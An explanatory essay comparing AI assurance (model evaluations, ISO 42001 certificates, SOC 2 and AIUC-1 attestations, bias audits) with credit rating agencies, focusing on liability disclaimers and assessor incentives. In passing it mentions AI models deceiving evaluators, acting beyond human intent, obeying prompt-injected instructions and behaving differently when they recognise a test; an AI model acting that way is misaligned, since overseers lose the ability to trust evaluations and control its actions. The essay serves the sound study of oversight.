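# Liability disclaimers in AI assurance and the record of credit rating agencies

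## What AI assurance and credit ratings are, and who relies on them

AI assurance is work in which an outside party examines an AI system, or the company that develops it, and reports a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence. It may be called evaluation, audit, certification, verification or attestation, and any organisation that does it is an assessor. Companies seek these reports because they want customers, investors, insurers and regulators to trust their systems. Yet many assessors set terms that allow only the company that hired them to rely on the findings and that leave the assessor owing little or nothing if the findings are wrong.

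Credit rating agencies, private firms that grade how likely a borrower is to repay, worked on similar terms for decades. Borrowers paid their fees, and the agencies told investors that a grade was only an opinion. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their top grade to tens of thousands of mortgage securities, then had to withdraw it from a large share of them. Courts, economists and legislators have examined that record ever since, so it offers evidence about assessments issued with disclaimers that the much younger AI assurance industry cannot yet provide.

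### Four forms of AI assurance

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the country's AI assurance market at more than 524 companies and £1.01 billion of value added in 2024, with independent assessors making up only a small part. The assessors' work takes four main forms.

In a model evaluation, researchers test what a model can do and how it behaves. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It measures how well agents carry out computer tasks and, more recently, whether they might take actions that no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain them. In 2026 METR published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which it carried out before Anthropic released the model. Apollo Research does similar work, testing models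 for deceptive behaviour.

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies would normally charge for. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it does not depend on any developer for income. It does depend on them for access, because no outsider can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Access also comes with secrecy. Under *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. METR's early arrangements were more restrictive. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* asked readers not to regard METR as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because those were informal pilots under nondisclosure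 agreements, and METR had neither the right to disclose its findings outside the labs nor the access that a proper evaluation needs.

Certification of a management system assesses the company instead of the model. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation governs its AI, including who answers for a system and how staff identify and treat its risks. A certification body compares the company's procedures with the standard and issues a certificate if they conform. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers; BSI, the British standards company, advertises accreditation from three of them. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms, holds an ISO 42001 certificate, which is evidence of how the company is run but only indirect evidence of how its agents will behave.

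The accountant's attestation report comes from the older practice of checking companies that process other companies' data. As Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* explains, certified public accountants examine such a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and issue a "SOC 2" report. This report usually goes only to customers who ask for it and agree to keep it confidential. A shorter report, SOC 3, is for general use, and vendors can post it on a website.

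SOC 2 does not cover failures specific to AI agents, such as obeying hostile instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025 to fill that gap. Certification involves more than 50 controls and thousands of adversarial test scenarios. In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, partnered with AIUC on an offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The two describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). Journal of Accountancy reports that the offering is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

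The work behind an AIUC-1 certificate is divided in an unusual way. The vendor of the AI agent picks an auditing firm, such as Schellman or BSI, which collects evidence and writes the report. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The standard also doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product, with which tools and data, is examined. AIUC's founders answer that selling insurance gives them a reason to certify carefully, because AIUC would bear the losses on a certified agent. Assessors can also be clients. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has had one of its own AI systems certified and is joining the group of security leaders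 that helps shape the standard.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates between groups. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40/50, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a poor result as long as it publishes that result. Firms such as the American company BABL AI conduct these audits.

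The four forms differ most in who controls the money and the paper.

| Form, with an example | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who sees the full findings | Who acts on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model evaluation (METR on Claude Opus 5.5) | Donors; developers supply free model access | The developer, by granting access; the assessor may decline | The developer and the researchers involved; the public reads what METR publishes | The developer, governments, the public |
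| Management-system certificate (Fieldguide's ISO/IEC 42001) | The certified company | The certified company | The certified company; outsiders see the certificate | Customers' purchasing and security teams |
| Attestation report (SOC 2, with AIUC-1) | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, and customers who ask | Customers; for AIUC-1, also the insurer |
| Bias audit (New York City) | The employer or the maker of the tool | The employer or the maker of the tool | Whoever commissioned it; the public sees a summary | Employers and the city's enforcement staff |

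Outside METR's kind of work, the company under examination chooses and pays the assessor. Whether such an assessor counts as independent depends on the definition. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "third-party" for any assessor outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, and favour third parties because they have fewer conflicts of interest. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, call an assessor a second party if it has a contract with the company it examines, and a third party only if it has no such contract, such as one appointed by a government. They add that the distinction is less clear in practice and that people call both kinds "independent". By this stricter definition, most commercial AI assurance is second-party work, including nearly everything that vendors advertise as third-party.

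The commercial tie shows in how assessors talk about their customers. When Schellman set out to become an ISO 42001 certifier, it told Accounting Today that it wanted to be "a true partner" to organisations. That is an ordinary aim for a professional firm, but it is awkward for a buyer to read about the firm that judged the seller.

### Clients, relying parties and bystanders

A single report can affect people with very different relationships to the assessor. Suppose a software company has a customer-service agent certified and then sells it to a bank. The software company is the client, which signed the contract with the assessor, paid the fee and received the report. The bank is a relying party. It had no contract with the assessor, but its security team read the report and bought the agent partly because of it. If the agent then leaks the account details of one of the bank's customers,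 that customer is a bystander, who never saw the report, had no dealings with the software company and may not have known that an AI system was involved.

Clients can protect themselves by contract, at least in principle, and they know what they asked the assessor to examine. Relying parties often know less. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman and so sells these assessments, warns in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that when an assessor agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, customers can mistake the limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a vendor of customer-service agents that is itself certified, advises buyers to ask for the report rather than rely on the badge, because a certificate typically covers specific products and not the whole company. It also says that certification does not guarantee that an agent is safe.

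Bystanders cannot take such precautions, and for the most capable models they may be the largest group by far. If an assessor finds a model's safeguards adequate and someone then uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients are bystanders to the assessment.

Governments are also becoming relying parties. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on leading developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check whether their safeguards work. Desai notes that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments that differ greatly in rigour.

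### Bonds, ratings and the downgrades of 2007–2010

Officials considering AI assurance have mostly looked to financial auditing as a model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Financial Assurance* (2024) called it "an obvious referent". But AI assessors have no equivalent of the public oversight board that registers auditors of US public companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Zeltser sees the closest precedent for AIUC-1 in credit ratings, where the company being rated pays the rating agency.

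A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. A company or government (the issuer) borrows, for example, $100 million from many investors at once, pays them interest on fixed dates and returns the money at the end of the term. Few investors have time to study every issuer's finances, so they look at a credit rating, a letter grade in which an outside firm states how likely the issuer is to pay in full and on time. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to D, for an issuer that has already defaulted. Moody's uses slightly different letters. Bonds rated BBB or above are "investment grade", and those below are "speculative" or "junk". AAA means that default is a remote possibility. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which examined the agencies after the 2008 financial crisis, put the traditional probability of default for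 AAA investments at under 1%. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress set up, counted only six private-sector companies in the United States with an AAA rating in early 2010.

For their first sixty years the agencies sold ratings to investors, starting with John Moody's 1909 manual of railway bond grades. In the early 1970s they began to charge issuers instead, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Lawrence White, an economist at New York University, has written that nobody has definitively established why, but he lists several possible reasons. Cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying for them. The collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 frightened lenders, and sound issuers became willing to pay for proof that they were sound. Regulation had also made issuers need ratings. From 1936 US bank regulators barred banks from buying speculative bonds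 and used the agencies' manuals to identify them, so an issuer without a good rating lost a large class of buyers.

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds. To specify whose ratings counted, it created the category of "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" and put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Other regulators then used the category in their own rules. A high rating from a recognised agency now gave many investors legal permission to buy a bond as well as information about it, so even an investor who doubted the rating could have a reason to want it.

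From the 1990s the agencies earned a growing share of their income from rating products more complicated than an ordinary bond. A mortgage-backed security is a bond repaid from the monthly payments on a pool of home loans. The bank that assembles the pool sells it in slices that absorb losses in a fixed order. A simplified pool of $100 million might have a bottom slice of $5 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a top slice of $80 million. If borrowers fail to repay $10 million, the bottom slice loses all $5 million, the middle slice loses $5 million and the top slice loses nothing. Because the lower slices absorb losses first, a pool of "subprime" loans, made to people with weak credit histories, could yield bonds with an AAA grade.

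To create a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a bank buys the middle slices of, say, a hundred such pools, combines them and slices the result again, with the top 80% again graded AAA. The grade makes sense if the pools fail at different times and in different places, since a few worthless slices among a hundred do little harm. But if house prices fall across the country and every pool loses $20 million, every bottom and middle slice becomes worthless. The top slices of the original pools lose nothing, while the CDO, which owns only middle slices, pays its AAA investors nothing. The rating therefore depended on an estimate of how likely the pools were to fail together, and the estimate from the agencies' models was far too low.

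American house prices began to fall in 2006. On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime mortgage securities and S&P warned that it might downgrade 612. More downgrades followed over the next three years. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007, and that 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The Senate subcommittee found that 93% of AAA-rated subprime securities issued in 2006, and 91% of those issued in 2007, were eventually downgraded to junk.

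Like the credit rating agencies that made those errors, many AI assessors now take fees from the companies they assess and disclaim liability to the people who read their findings. The question is whether those findings can still be a credible signal that an AI system is safe.

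## What makes an assessor's verdict credible

Anyone can claim that a system is safe, and a false claim takes no more effort than a true one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave economists their standard account of when an audience can still learn something from a claim or qualification. It is about employers, who cannot see how productive an applicant will be and have to guess from things such as education.

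In Spence's main example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2, and schooling makes neither more productive. A unit of schooling costs the first group 1, in effort as well as money, and the second group 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without studying. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than 1. Only the more productive workers study, so employers are right to infer productivity from schooling. If the same schooling cost everyone 0.75, everyone would study and employers could learn nothing about productivity from a diploma.

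A safety certificate resembles the diploma in Spence's model of the job market. Vendors of safe and unsafe systems pay the same fee for it, so it distinguishes them only if an unsafe vendor finds it harder to get, which depends on how strictly the assessor judges. A pass takes the assessor about as much work to write as a fail, so any added loss from a false pass has to come later, when someone discovers it. Spence remarked that job applicants need costly signals because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliable ones. Assessors issue verdicts regularly, so they could build such a reputation.

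Legal scholars built the theory of gatekeepers on that difference. In *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, Gilson and Kraakman (1984) considered companies that want to sell securities to investors who have never heard of them. Investors have little reason to trust such a company's own assurances. An established investment bank or accounting firm can vouch for the company with its own reputation, because it will deal with the same investors repeatedly. Gilson and Kraakman called these firms "reputational intermediaries" and gave credit rating agencies as the most obvious example in finance.

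*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they might have prevented but did not commit or mainly benefit from. Auditors are the usual example, because they can stop a company by withholding a signature it needs. The theory expects them to refuse to sign because, as *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) summarizes it, a gatekeeper usually has less to gain from the misconduct than its client does, and more to lose.

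### What an assessor can lose

An assessor that loses its reputation loses future business. In *Investment Bank Reputation, Information Production, and Financial Intermediation*, Chemmanur and Fulghieri (1994) modelled banks that evaluate companies for a fee and report to investors. Strict evaluation costs the bank money, and investors cannot see how strict it was, so they judge the bank by how its earlier offerings turned out. A bank with a good record therefore has a reason to keep evaluating strictly.

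Damages are the money a court orders an assessor to pay people its verdict harmed. They rise with the harm a false verdict does until the assessor runs out of money, whereas the assessor's reputational loss can't exceed the value of its future business.

An assessor that needs a government licence to trade can be shut down by losing it. Several US proposals would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify AI developers, and revoke the licences of any that grade too easily. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that this threat works only if a public body has the expertise to second-guess the verifiers' technical judgments. A government with such a body, he argues, would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

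Some gatekeepers risk their own money on their verdicts. An investment bank may buy a client's entire bond issue before reselling it, and then takes the loss if the bonds are worth less than it told investors. Similarly, an insurer that inspects a factory and then covers it against fire has to pay if it burns.

Professional conscience also discourages false reports, since many people would find it painful to sign one they knew to be false. Spence counted such "psychic" costs alongside monetary ones. But readers of a report cannot see the assessor's conscience, and clients who choose their own assessors can pass over the scrupulous ones. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) adds that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services, and only incidentally to detect and deter misconduct.

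### When honesty pays

In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, Frank Partnoy, then a law professor at the University of San Diego, objected that the scholars who relied on gatekeepers' reputations had not calculated whether a gatekeeper could profit by lying. He imagined a gatekeeper that can earn a $5 fee by certifying that securities worth $25 are worth $50. Buyers who discover the lie will trust the gatekeeper less in future. A profit-seeking gatekeeper will lie if the present value of the fees it expects to lose is less than $5.

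With damages included, an assessor does better by being honest when

gain from a lenient verdict < chance of exposure × (reputational loss + damages)

The assessor's gain may be a fee, the client's future business, or the money saved by testing less. The chance of exposure is the probability that people find out the verdict was wrong and blame the assessor.

The figures below are illustrative. An established firm can gain $2 million by passing a system it should fail. It has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost it $20 million in future business. A court might add $30 million in damages, unless the contract caps them at the firm's $1 million fee. The last row shows a start-up with $5 million in cash and future business combined.

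| Assessor and its liability | Loss if exposed | Expected cost at 5% | Better choice, for a $2m gain | Chance of exposure that would make honesty pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established firm, no damages | $20m | $1m | Leniency | Over 10% |
| Established firm, $30m damages | $50m | $2.5m | Honesty | Over 4% |
| Established firm, damages capped at $1m | $21m | $1.05m | Leniency | Over 9.5% |
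| Start-up, with or without damages | At most $5m | At most $0.25m | Leniency | Over 40% |

With the cap, the established firm is in almost the same position as it would be with no liability. The cap makes hardly any difference to the start-up, because a claimant who wins $30 million against it can collect no more than it has. Deleting the disclaimer from the start-up's contract would therefore do little for readers of its reports, unless somebody with more money backed the start-up. Deleting it from the established firm's contract would change that firm's best choice.

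Even the result in the second row is fragile, because the calculation uses the same probability for exposure and a court award. People may learn that a verdict was wrong without anyone winning a lawsuit. If only half of exposures led to damages, the expected cost would be 5% × $20 million plus 2.5% × $30 million, or $1.75 million, and leniency would pay again. The loss also comes later than the gain, and Partnoy notes that gatekeepers discount future losses more heavily when interest rates are high. At 10% a year, an expected cost of $2.5 million due in five years is worth about $1.55 million today, which is also less than the gain.

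A firm's decisions also depend on the incentives of the individuals within it. Partnoy observes that most gatekeepers pay annual bonuses, so an employee can collect this year's reward for pleasing a client and leave colleagues to bear the loss. By contrast, partners who could lose everything may refuse risks that look favourable on average.

### Verdicts that sell without belief

Exposure reduces an assessor's future business only if clients leave once people stop believing its verdicts. Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argued that clients of the rating agencies had little reason to leave. Ratings had, in his view, become less and less informative to investors since the mid-1970s, and the agencies had missed a run of defaults and sudden collapses, yet they were more prosperous than ever. He attributed this to financial rules that depended on recognised agencies'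 ratings. Those rules turned a rating into what he called a "regulatory license", which issuers would pay for whether or not anyone believed the rating.

Partnoy (2009), in *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, compared a credit rating to a driver's licence when he addressed the Securities and Exchange Commission after the 2008 crash. One of the Commission's rules allowed money market funds to buy only highly rated bonds. He said the agencies were "no longer constrained by reputation".

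A regulatory licence shrinks the reputational loss in the honesty condition. Suppose that $15 million of the established firm's $20 million in future business comes from clients who need its verdict to satisfy a rule. Exposure would then cost the firm only the other $5 million, and the damages needed to make honesty more profitable would rise from just over $20 million to just over $35 million.

Partnoy found the same pattern in product testing. Gilson and Kraakman had cited Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American body whose mark appears on electrical goods, as another private certifier that depended on its reputation. Partnoy agreed that this was true of its early decades, when it was a nonprofit founded by fire insurers and had no regulatory support. By 2001, however, he counted more than a hundred provisions of US federal regulations that mentioned UL by name. He argued that UL's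 success no longer proved its labels accurate, because manufacturers needed the mark anyway, though he did not claim that the labels were inaccurate. He placed *Consumer Reports*, the magazine that rates products for its readers, at the other extreme, as a purely private rater.

Other people close to the ratings business reached similar conclusions. Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, called the letters that gave the agencies their recognised status "essentially regulatory license". A Moody's executive, Thomas McGuire, had complained in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was a "chronic sickness" in his industry.

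The licence is probably not the whole explanation. Ratings did correlate with default rates, as Partnoy accepted, although he attributed much of the correlation to agencies changing their grades after bad news was public. After 2008 Congress removed some of the references to ratings from federal rules, yet Langenbucher notes that the same few agencies still dominate the market and issuers still pay them. Habit may explain some of that, as may private investment guidelines and loan contracts, which had copied the regulators' reliance on ratings.

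AI assurance already has small-scale versions of the licence. New York City's law requires the employers it covers to buy a bias audit, whatever they think of the auditor. A liability shield, which protects a developer from some lawsuits if an approved assessor has certified it, would be a far more valuable licence. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have created one. Weil objects that a developer with a shield does only what earns the shield instead of looking for every cost-effective way to reduce risk.

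### The argument against disclaimed assurance

The case for distrusting reports that come with disclaimers can be put in four steps.

1. A verdict is credible only if a false one would cost the assessor more than it gains.
2. Disclaimers of reliance and liability caps remove most of the legal cost of a false verdict.
3. Where the assessed company pays, the threat to the assessor's reputation does not replace that legal cost.
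4. Therefore disclaimed assurance is weak evidence of safety.

The argument also depends on nothing else filling the gap left by disclaimed liability. That is a fair assumption for most AI assessors today, because they hold no licence that a regulator could revoke over a bad verdict and they insure nobody against their own mistakes. AIUC, which sells insurance on the AI agents it certifies, is an exception.

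Step 1 fails when readers can check the verdict themselves. If an assessor publishes its test questions, the model's answers and the scoring rules, and the public can use the model, any competent person can repeat the work, so the assessor's motives hardly matter. Even partial checking helps. In the table, the established firm with no legal liability becomes honest once the chance of exposure passes 10%.

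Outsiders can check a finding of danger much more easily than a finding of safety, however. An assessor that reports a dangerous behaviour can show others how to produce it, but when an assessor reports finding none, readers must trust that it looked hard enough, and they cannot test an unreleased model themselves. Later events may not reveal a wrong verdict either. If an assessor puts the yearly chance of a serious failure at 0.1% when it is really 2%, no such failure will occur in about 98 years out of 100, and the verdict will look sound. Partnoy saw the same difficulty in securities, whose prices fall for many reasons besides a gatekeeper's error. He wrote that sellers have an incentive to "milk" their reputations when buyers cannot judge quality even after the purchase.

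One objection to step 2 is that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Langenbucher explains that this is part of the theoretical appeal of making gatekeepers liable to outsiders, because the client cannot negotiate away the claims of people who never signed the contract. But this helps outsiders only if they have a right to sue. Neither the United States nor Germany makes auditors strictly liable to investors, even after the accounting frauds at Enron and Wirecard.

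The most influential reply to step 3 is Judge Easterbrook's opinion in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (Easterbrook, 1990). The DiLeos had invested in Continental Illinois, a large American bank that nearly collapsed in the 1980s because of bad loans. They sued its auditor, now Ernst & Young, for helping to hide the losses. Easterbrook upheld the dismissal of their suit, partly because the complaint did not identify a single loan that the auditor should have caught. He also thought the accusation made no economic sense. An accountant's "greatest asset is its reputation for honesty", he wrote, and two years of audit fees could not come close to what the firm would lose if people believed it would cover up a client's fraud.

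In the honesty condition, Easterbrook assumed a very large reputational loss and a small gain, which is plausible for a firm with thousands of clients. If exposure would cost the established firm $200 million instead of $20 million, a chance of exposure just over 1% would be enough to keep it honest. But he was deciding what a court could infer from a complaint, without evidence of how often auditors give way to clients. The accusation was also fraud, which is a bigger step than testing a little less thoroughly or reading an ambiguous result generously. And he did not rely on reputation alone. He wrote that an employee who hid a fraud would end a promising career by "imposing large damages on the partnership", and the partners were exposed to much of that loss, a threat that disclaimers and caps are meant to remove.

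Scholars applied the same reasoning to rating agencies with less caution. Partnoy quotes a claim from a 1999 law review article that the agencies' interest in their reputations "suffices as an incentive for diligent service". The mass downgrades of mortgage securities began eight years later. *Intermediaries Revisited* notes that theory predicts certifiers who stay in the market for years will be nearly infallible, yet critics have repeatedly accused even the most established ones of laxity and self-dealing. It treats the rating agencies' failure as the most prominent case. Economists have since measured how much payment by issuers biased the ratings.

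Twenty years after their article, and after the Enron scandal, Gilson and Kraakman wrote that they had been "too sanguine" about reputational intermediaries. They now thought an investment bank probably cares more about its reputation among the companies that hire it than among the ordinary investors who read its analysts' reports. This is the best support for step 3. When an assessor's clients are the companies it examines, part of the reputation it protects may be for being easy to work with.

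Even where clients value a reputation for accuracy, an assessor's desire for one can distort its reports. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses an expert who cares only about seeming well informed and whose audience later compares the report with what happened. Such an expert typically does not report truthfully, and the audience can learn only part of what the expert knows. For example, an assessor whose tests turn up a faint warning sign in a model that everyone considers safe might leave it out, because a false alarm would make the assessor look incompetent.

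Reputation protects readers least when the assessor is new. Langenbucher writes that the new specialist firms that check AI systems have little reputation to put at stake, and concludes that they have a rational incentive to certify too generously. The start-up in the last row of the table is an example of such a firm.

The conclusion in step 4 is too broad, because step 3 covers only assessors that take money from the companies they examine, and METR takes none. If an assessor gains nothing from leniency, even a small penalty for error is enough to keep it honest, so readers lose little when its report disclaims liability. But an assessor usually gains something from leniency. A nonprofit, for example, could lose access to the developer's next model if its report is harsh. If its donors support the work because they fear AI, however, it may do better by sounding alarmed, and readers should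 then give more weight to its reassurances than to its warnings.

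## What the disclaimers say

Assessors use disclaimers for two purposes, often within a single paragraph. Some disclaimers release the assessor from damages for a false verdict, and the argument against disclaimed assurance is about these. Others describe what the assessor tested, for how long and on whose information. A report without this second kind would deserve less trust.

One way to tell informative disclaimers from uninformative ones is to ask whether the wording would have to change if the assessor had done different work. Readers learn something from "We tested the model for ten days and could not see its reasoning" because it is true of only some assessments. "We accept no liability for any use of this report" fits careful and careless assessments equally well, so it cannot help readers distinguish them. Similarly, schooling in Spence's model cannot distinguish workers if it is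 equally burdensome for all of them.

### Eight kinds of clause

Accountants have the most standardised wording. Under the US attestation standard AT-C 205, if only some readers can properly interpret a report, the accountant must include a restricted-use clause that names those readers and states that the report is "intended solely for the information and use of" them. In a SOC 2 report, the clause typically names the vendor, its customers and prospective customers, their auditors, and regulators, as long as they understand the service and its controls.

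A disclaimer of reliance says that readers are not entitled to depend on the findings at all. S&P tells readers not to rely on its published ratings and research, which it says do not replace their own skill, judgment and experience. Moody's tells members of the public that it would be reckless to base an investment decision on its ratings. Neither agency can stop an ordinary investor from looking up a public rating, so these warnings matter mainly if that investor later complains.

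Both agencies also supply their ratings "as is", without promising accuracy, completeness or fitness for any purpose. Both exclude liability for losses, including those caused by their own negligence. Moody's makes an exception for fraud, wilful misconduct and any other liability that the law does not let it exclude. In a private contract, an assessor is more likely to cap its liability, often at the amount of the fee.

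Two further clauses deal with outsiders. In a client indemnity, the client promises to pay the assessor's costs if somebody else sues. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does not regard an accountant as independent if the audited company has agreed to cover the accountant's own negligence, because the agreement would weaken a main incentive to be objective. That rule applies to audits of public companies, not to AI assessments. Accounting and consulting firms also commonly ask outsiders to sign a release letter before reading a report written for someone else. The outsider accepts that the assessor owes them nothing, and usually agrees to keep the report confidential. The bank in the earlier example might have to sign one before its security team could read the report on the customer-service agent it was thinking of buying.

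Calling a verdict an opinion ordinarily means that competent people could disagree with it. The term also has a legal use, which the rating agencies turned into a constitutional defence. S&P describes its ratings as "statements of opinion as of the date they are expressed". DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, a template for assessors, uses the phrase "In our opinion, based on the information provided to us".

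Finally, clauses on scope and date state what the assessor examined and when, and some are compulsory. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for organisations that certify management systems, requires every audit report to state that the auditors worked from a sample of the available information. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier must therefore disclose this limit in its report to the client, but most outsiders see only the certificate. New York City's rules on hiring tools serve outsiders better, because the summary that an employer publishes must give the date of the bias audit, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know.

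| Clause | AI assurance and attestation | S&P and Moody's | Would it change with the work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted use | SOC 2 reports name the permitted readers | Moody's warns off the public | In part |
| Disclaimer of reliance | Outsiders accept it in release letters | S&P tells readers not to rely on its content | No |
| No warranty | Fin's guide warns that a certificate does not guarantee a safe agent | Both supply ratings "as is" | No |
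| Liability exclusion or cap | Contract cap, often the fee | Both exclude liability for negligence | No |
| Client indemnity | A term of the client's contract | Absent from the public notices | No |
| Release letter | Outsiders sign before reading | None, because anyone can see a public rating | No |
| Opinion | DSSG's template ties the opinion to listed evidence | Both call every rating an opinion | Only if the assessor gives the basis |
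| Scope and date | New York summaries give the data source and audit date | S&P dates its opinions; neither agency audits what issuers tell it | Yes, if specific |

The rating agencies' notices are nearly the same for a government bond and for a slice of subprime mortgages. Both agencies usefully disclose that issuers pay them, and Moody's gives the range of its fees. But an investor comparing two AAA bonds could not have told from these notices which grade rested on better evidence.

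DSSG's template has no disclaimer of reliance, no warranty clause and no limit on liability, although an assessor could put those terms in its contract. It has blanks for the people interviewed, the documents reviewed and the date. The lowest of its four grades means the assessor had "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so a developer that withholds documents gets a bad grade instead of a good grade with a caveat.

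### Three hard cases

A disclaimer such as "We had two weeks' access to an earlier version" is informative because it would be false of other assessments, although it would also help the assessor in court. METR publishes limits of this kind. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. Readers could therefore see that the findings were already two months old when the report was published in May.

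Most readers do not know what "an earlier version" implies, so a relying party could mistake the phrase for a minor technicality. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that even tests of the final version miss a lot. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

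*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors attach explicit assumptions to each finding and withdraw the finding automatically once an important assumption no longer holds, because a correct conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". An assessor following this advice might write that its finding lapses if the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools, so readers would know when to stop relying on it.

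On its own, the phrase "in our opinion, based on the information provided to us" hardly distinguishes one AI assessment from another. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and current practice reaches the lowest level at best.

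The phrase becomes informative once the assessor lists the information. The list in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, includes a version of the report with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions. Readers can then tell that METR checked the company's reasoning and had some private evidence to check it against.

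S&P's statement that it does not audit the information it receives is partly informative. It accurately describes how S&P works, which a newcomer may not know. But investors in mortgage securities also needed to know whether the bank that supplied the loan data had checked every borrower's income or none, and the statement would be the same in either case.

SOC 2 reports are restricted to readers who understand the system, and there is a good reason for this. A vendor's controls may work only if the customer does its part, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave, and a reader who doesn't know this could overestimate the service's safety. When the accountant lists what readers must understand, the list is specific to the service and gives them useful information, but the sentence excluding everyone else is always the same. The accountant could protect many of those outsiders better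 by explaining the customer's role than by forbidding them to use the report. The restriction is also hard to reconcile with the vendor's marketing if the vendor displays a SOC 2 badge to the people the accountant has excluded.

### How contracts shape published findings

If a contract term keeps something out of a report, readers can't allow for the omission as they could for a limitation printed in the report. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

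One exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), which includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. The excerpts cover publication and confidentiality, not liability. A tester may use its own work for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial and reveals no confidential information, and if OpenAI has approved the text in writing beforehand. "Confidential information" includes the tester's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement. Under one excerpt, most of the secrecy ends after two years, though not for trade secrets, and results from models that OpenAI has made generally available are exempt.

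Under those terms, a tester that found a dangerous behaviour before release could not publish the finding without OpenAI's permission. The tester could repeat the test on the public version and publish that result, but this may come too late for the decision the test was meant to inform. OpenAI says it reviews texts to protect confidential information and correct factual errors. It offers to pay all its assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment depend on the result.

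Two of METR's reports give an idea of what such a review removes. Lucas Sato, writing for METR, said the cuts to its GPT-5 report were details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato wrote that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. The second report concerned gpt-oss, OpenAI's models with downloadable weights. METR (2025) had advised OpenAI to give clear criteria for its risk thresholds, and its draft compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier version to show how the company had responded. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the company treats pre-release drafts as confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had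 acted on the advice.

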